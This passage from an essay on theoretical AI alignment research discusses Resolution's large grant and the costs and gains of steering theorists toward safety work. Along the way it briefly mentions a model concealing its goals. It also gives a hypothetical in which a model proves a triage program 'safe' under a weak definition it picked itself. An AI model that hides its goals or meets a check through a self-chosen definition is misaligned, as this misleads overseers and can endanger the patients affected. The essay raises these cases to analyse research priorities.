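The formula is far from supporting that use, because it is asymptotic and because networks trained by stochastic gradient descent need not behave like Bayesian learners. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate λ near the weights that training finds. AISI asks whether such estimates can predict sudden changes in a model's capability or honesty and help map the stages of training. A change in λ shows that a network's structure has changed, but a developer would need other evidence to know whether the network had become more or less honest.

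Timaeus is a research organization that applies this theory to alignment. Jesse Hoogland, who helped lead it, had criticized classical learning theory for pursuing the wrong objectives. When Timaeus's researchers joined Resolution, a new organization, Resolution described the theory's limits in much the same way, saying it might identify when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

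### From small grants to one large bet

Resolution started in June 2026 as Sequent, with researchers from Timaeus and AISI's alignment team. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate papers. A month after it started, it had a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides this into $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

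The grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, which divided its money among 60 groups. Resolution argues that theories of learning and oversight depend on each other, and that separate organizations which exchange ideas every six months will have few chances to combine them before superintelligence arrives. For example, even if a debate protocol has a safe equilibrium, training may never reach it, and learning theory could show whether it does. The disadvantage of one large organization is that a few directors now decide, according to their own taste, what a large share of the money supports. Resolution gives its directors substantial autonomy and has set aside a small budget for outside research, which may help.

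Other institutions have made similar moves. Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on learners that decline unfamiliar inputs, directs research for a group on resilience at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. UK AISI also lists her as an adviser to the Alignment Project. ARIA, a British public agency, supports teams in category theory and formal verification under the name Safeguarded AI, according to its *Funded projects*. The founders of RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* come partly from cryptography and want to repeat its history, in which researchers turned vague ideas such as secrecy into precise definitions and then into working tools. They plan to work on impossibility results and on whether combining several guaranteed components preserves their guarantees.

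### Costs

The most visible drawback is that the theorems become more conditional. Resolution aims for asymptotic guarantees about training methods, under assumptions about how training behaves. It expects its proofs to concern toy models and does not intend to prove guarantees for neural networks. Like classical convergence results, asymptotic guarantees don't establish how much data or training is enough.

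Evidence that a theorem's conditions hold can be more useful than a tighter bound. Suppose a theorem limits the chance of disaster to 1 percent if training reaches an equilibrium, and a developer is 80 percent sure that it does. If disaster is assumed to be certain otherwise, the overall limit is 20.8 percent. Years of work that tightened the theorem's bound to 0.1 percent would lower the overall limit only to 20.1 percent, while a modest experiment that raised the developer's confidence to 90 percent would lower it to 10.9 percent.

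Definitions may also go out of date. The agenda calls for a measurable sign that a model is concealing a goal, but nobody knows whether future systems will have goals in a form that fits the definition. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he didn't know what it meant to ask whether a model is intrinsically evil or merely playing a role, and that he would try to find out. OpenAI gave the same uncertainty as a reason for its donation, saying in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* that breakthroughs might "change the shape of the alignment problem". Work on sharper PAC bounds avoids this problem because its definitions have been stable since the 1980s.

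Young theorists carry much of this risk. The Canadian grants in the Alignment Project pay $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension, and a doctorate takes much longer than that. A student who had prepared for a summer 2026 round found that there was none. Resolution plans to hire mostly experienced researchers and admits that this may reduce opportunities for people who still need mentoring, since it will compete for the senior staff who could mentor them. Daniel Murfet, its other scientific leader, gave up a tenured post in mathematics for this work, but he already had a reputation. These facts give reason to expect some harm to young theorists' careers, but they don't measure it.

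Alignment research can also help people build more capable systems. AISI asks why certain batch sizes and learning rates work better than others, and what determines how fast performance improves with size. Good answers would help any developer. Silverstein and Ganguli will test whether changing one component of the transformer, the standard design for language models, speeds up training and improves performance. They will also examine whether the predictability of their training method makes it easier to steer models towards aligned behaviour. Resolution will publish openly by default, after checking each result for harmful uses. Such a check is difficult for a theorem about training, because people who want safer models would use it in the same way as people who want more capable ones.

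Funders could also draw theorists away from work on efficiency, though the new money may simply bring in more people. Less work on efficiency would hurt safety too. Irving thinks safe training methods may be slower and more expensive than the others, and he mentions that developers might accept a slowdown of two to ten times during a pause. They would be much less willing to do so in a race. A theorist who made a safe method five times cheaper might then do more good than one who proved another guarantee for it.

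### Gains

Irving hopes to give developers something more modest than a proof of safety. Resolution would identify an obstacle, show in a simple model that one algorithm fails because of it and another does not, and recommend that companies try the second at full scale. A theorem can help in this way even if its assumptions never hold exactly, because the developer can use them to decide what to measure. Human-feedback training offers a small precedent, since theory explained why a penalty for straying from the base model was needed and later suggested a better penalty.

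Impossibility results could give earlier warning than tests on current models. For example, Irving says that present systems can sustain only a few turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy decays, so experiments on them reveal little about systems that could argue for hundreds of turns. A theorist, however, can assume such a system and study the consequences. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who also advises the fund, says that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution has to withstand optimization pressure.

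Theory deserves less credit than this suggests. Researchers found the obfuscated arguments problem in experiments where people debated physics problems. Theorists showed only afterward why it might affect many kinds of oversight besides debate.

A negative result has a further use if people act on it. Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could say so loudly if it found only obstacles. It also wants its staff to celebrate negative results, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. That would remove one incentive that discourages such work elsewhere, though a funder who hoped for progress may eventually tire of paying for negative results.

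The most visible gain is in people working on alignment. Sixty projects now have funding for it, and some are led by researchers whose students will learn to treat misaligned systems as a normal subject for theorems. Even unsuccessful applicants had to read the questions and propose an approach. Some applicants will have relabelled work they were already doing, as happens with every fund, and it will only be possible to tell how many from their later papers.

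### When proofs become cheap

Irving sees theory as a good bet partly because AI systems may soon do much of it. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model to produce proofs by rewarding it for correct ones. Judging whether an experiment was worth running is much harder to automate. He thinks the AI companies do hardly any theory because decades of success with experiments have led them to rely on that approach.

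AI is advancing quickly. Resolution's founders cite a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, as a dramatic example of what frontier models can do. They say recent successes of this kind came from systems working through many well-defined problems on their own, but they expect their own research to begin with people and models taking turns. Language models also helped shorten the proof that a majority vote of three classifiers is an optimal PAC learner, and AI-discovered results may overturn the assumption behind one hardness theorem about alignment.

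This weakens the understanding between authors and referees that a difficult proof is evidence of its author's ability. If a model can remove a logarithmic factor in an afternoon, the proof is weak evidence, and a department that hires by counting such papers will learn little about its candidates. Choosing the right definition would then be the scarcer skill. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and they say current models lack the judgment of the best human researchers.

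A computer-checked proof cannot replace that judgment. Suppose a hospital asks a model to prove that its triage program is safe, and the model defines "safe" as an error rate of at most 1 percent. The lethal triage rule would meet that definition, and the proof would be valid.

Automating proofs could also strengthen the field's old emphasis on rates and bounds. Models do best on problems with a precise statement and a clear test of success. Open questions about rates fit that description much better than the search for a definition of catastrophe does. If journals and conferences continue to reward correct and difficult theorems, they may receive thousands more about average error. The outcome depends on whether referees ask for better questions or merely for harder proofs. Resolution itself is not confident that automation will help in time, because mistakes are hardest to catch where research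 relies on taste.

### The case against redirection

Much of the theory that funders now want for safety came from people who were not thinking about safety. Watanabe's work was about two decades old when alignment researchers took it up. Debate builds on interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. A funder that required projects to help with alignment would probably have rejected both. If a field moves everyone to current problems, it may have no useful theory when the problems change.

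This argument is based only on the successes. For every theory that proved useful decades later, there are many that nobody used, and history alone doesn't show how to divide the money. The argument also depends on there being enough time. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, though he hopes he is wrong. If he is right, theory that becomes useful after twenty years will come too late, and even directed theory may not be ready. Someone who expects superintelligence to take several decades has much more reason to let theorists choose their own problems.

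Others doubt that alignment needs much theory. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes these optimists before disputing them. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work, argues that models absorb human values from their training text and that developers can correct mistakes as models gradually improve. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also expects safeguards to improve step by step with the models. David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, co-authored the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, but even he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress on alignment, from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

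Their evidence comes from systems that people can still mostly supervise, so it is open to David Cox's objection to Breiman about predicting under new conditions. Irving gives an example from his time at DeepMind, where a model called Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems once the team trained it to write poetry as well. Newer models generalize better, and a developer could fix this failure once someone noticed it. The experiments so far can't show whether that remains possible with a system more capable than its developers.

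Paul Christiano's position allows for both views. The introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods completely fail. A backup can be worth having even if the main plan will probably work, and it needs only a small share of the researchers. It should also differ from the main plan. This favours theory, since companies already pay for experiments on a scale no charity can match.

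A more pessimistic objection is that neither theory nor experiments will be enough. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Eliezer Yudkowsky telling Irving in August 2026 that he expected present human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, the most valuable product of this funding would be an impossibility result clear enough to persuade governments and companies to stop.
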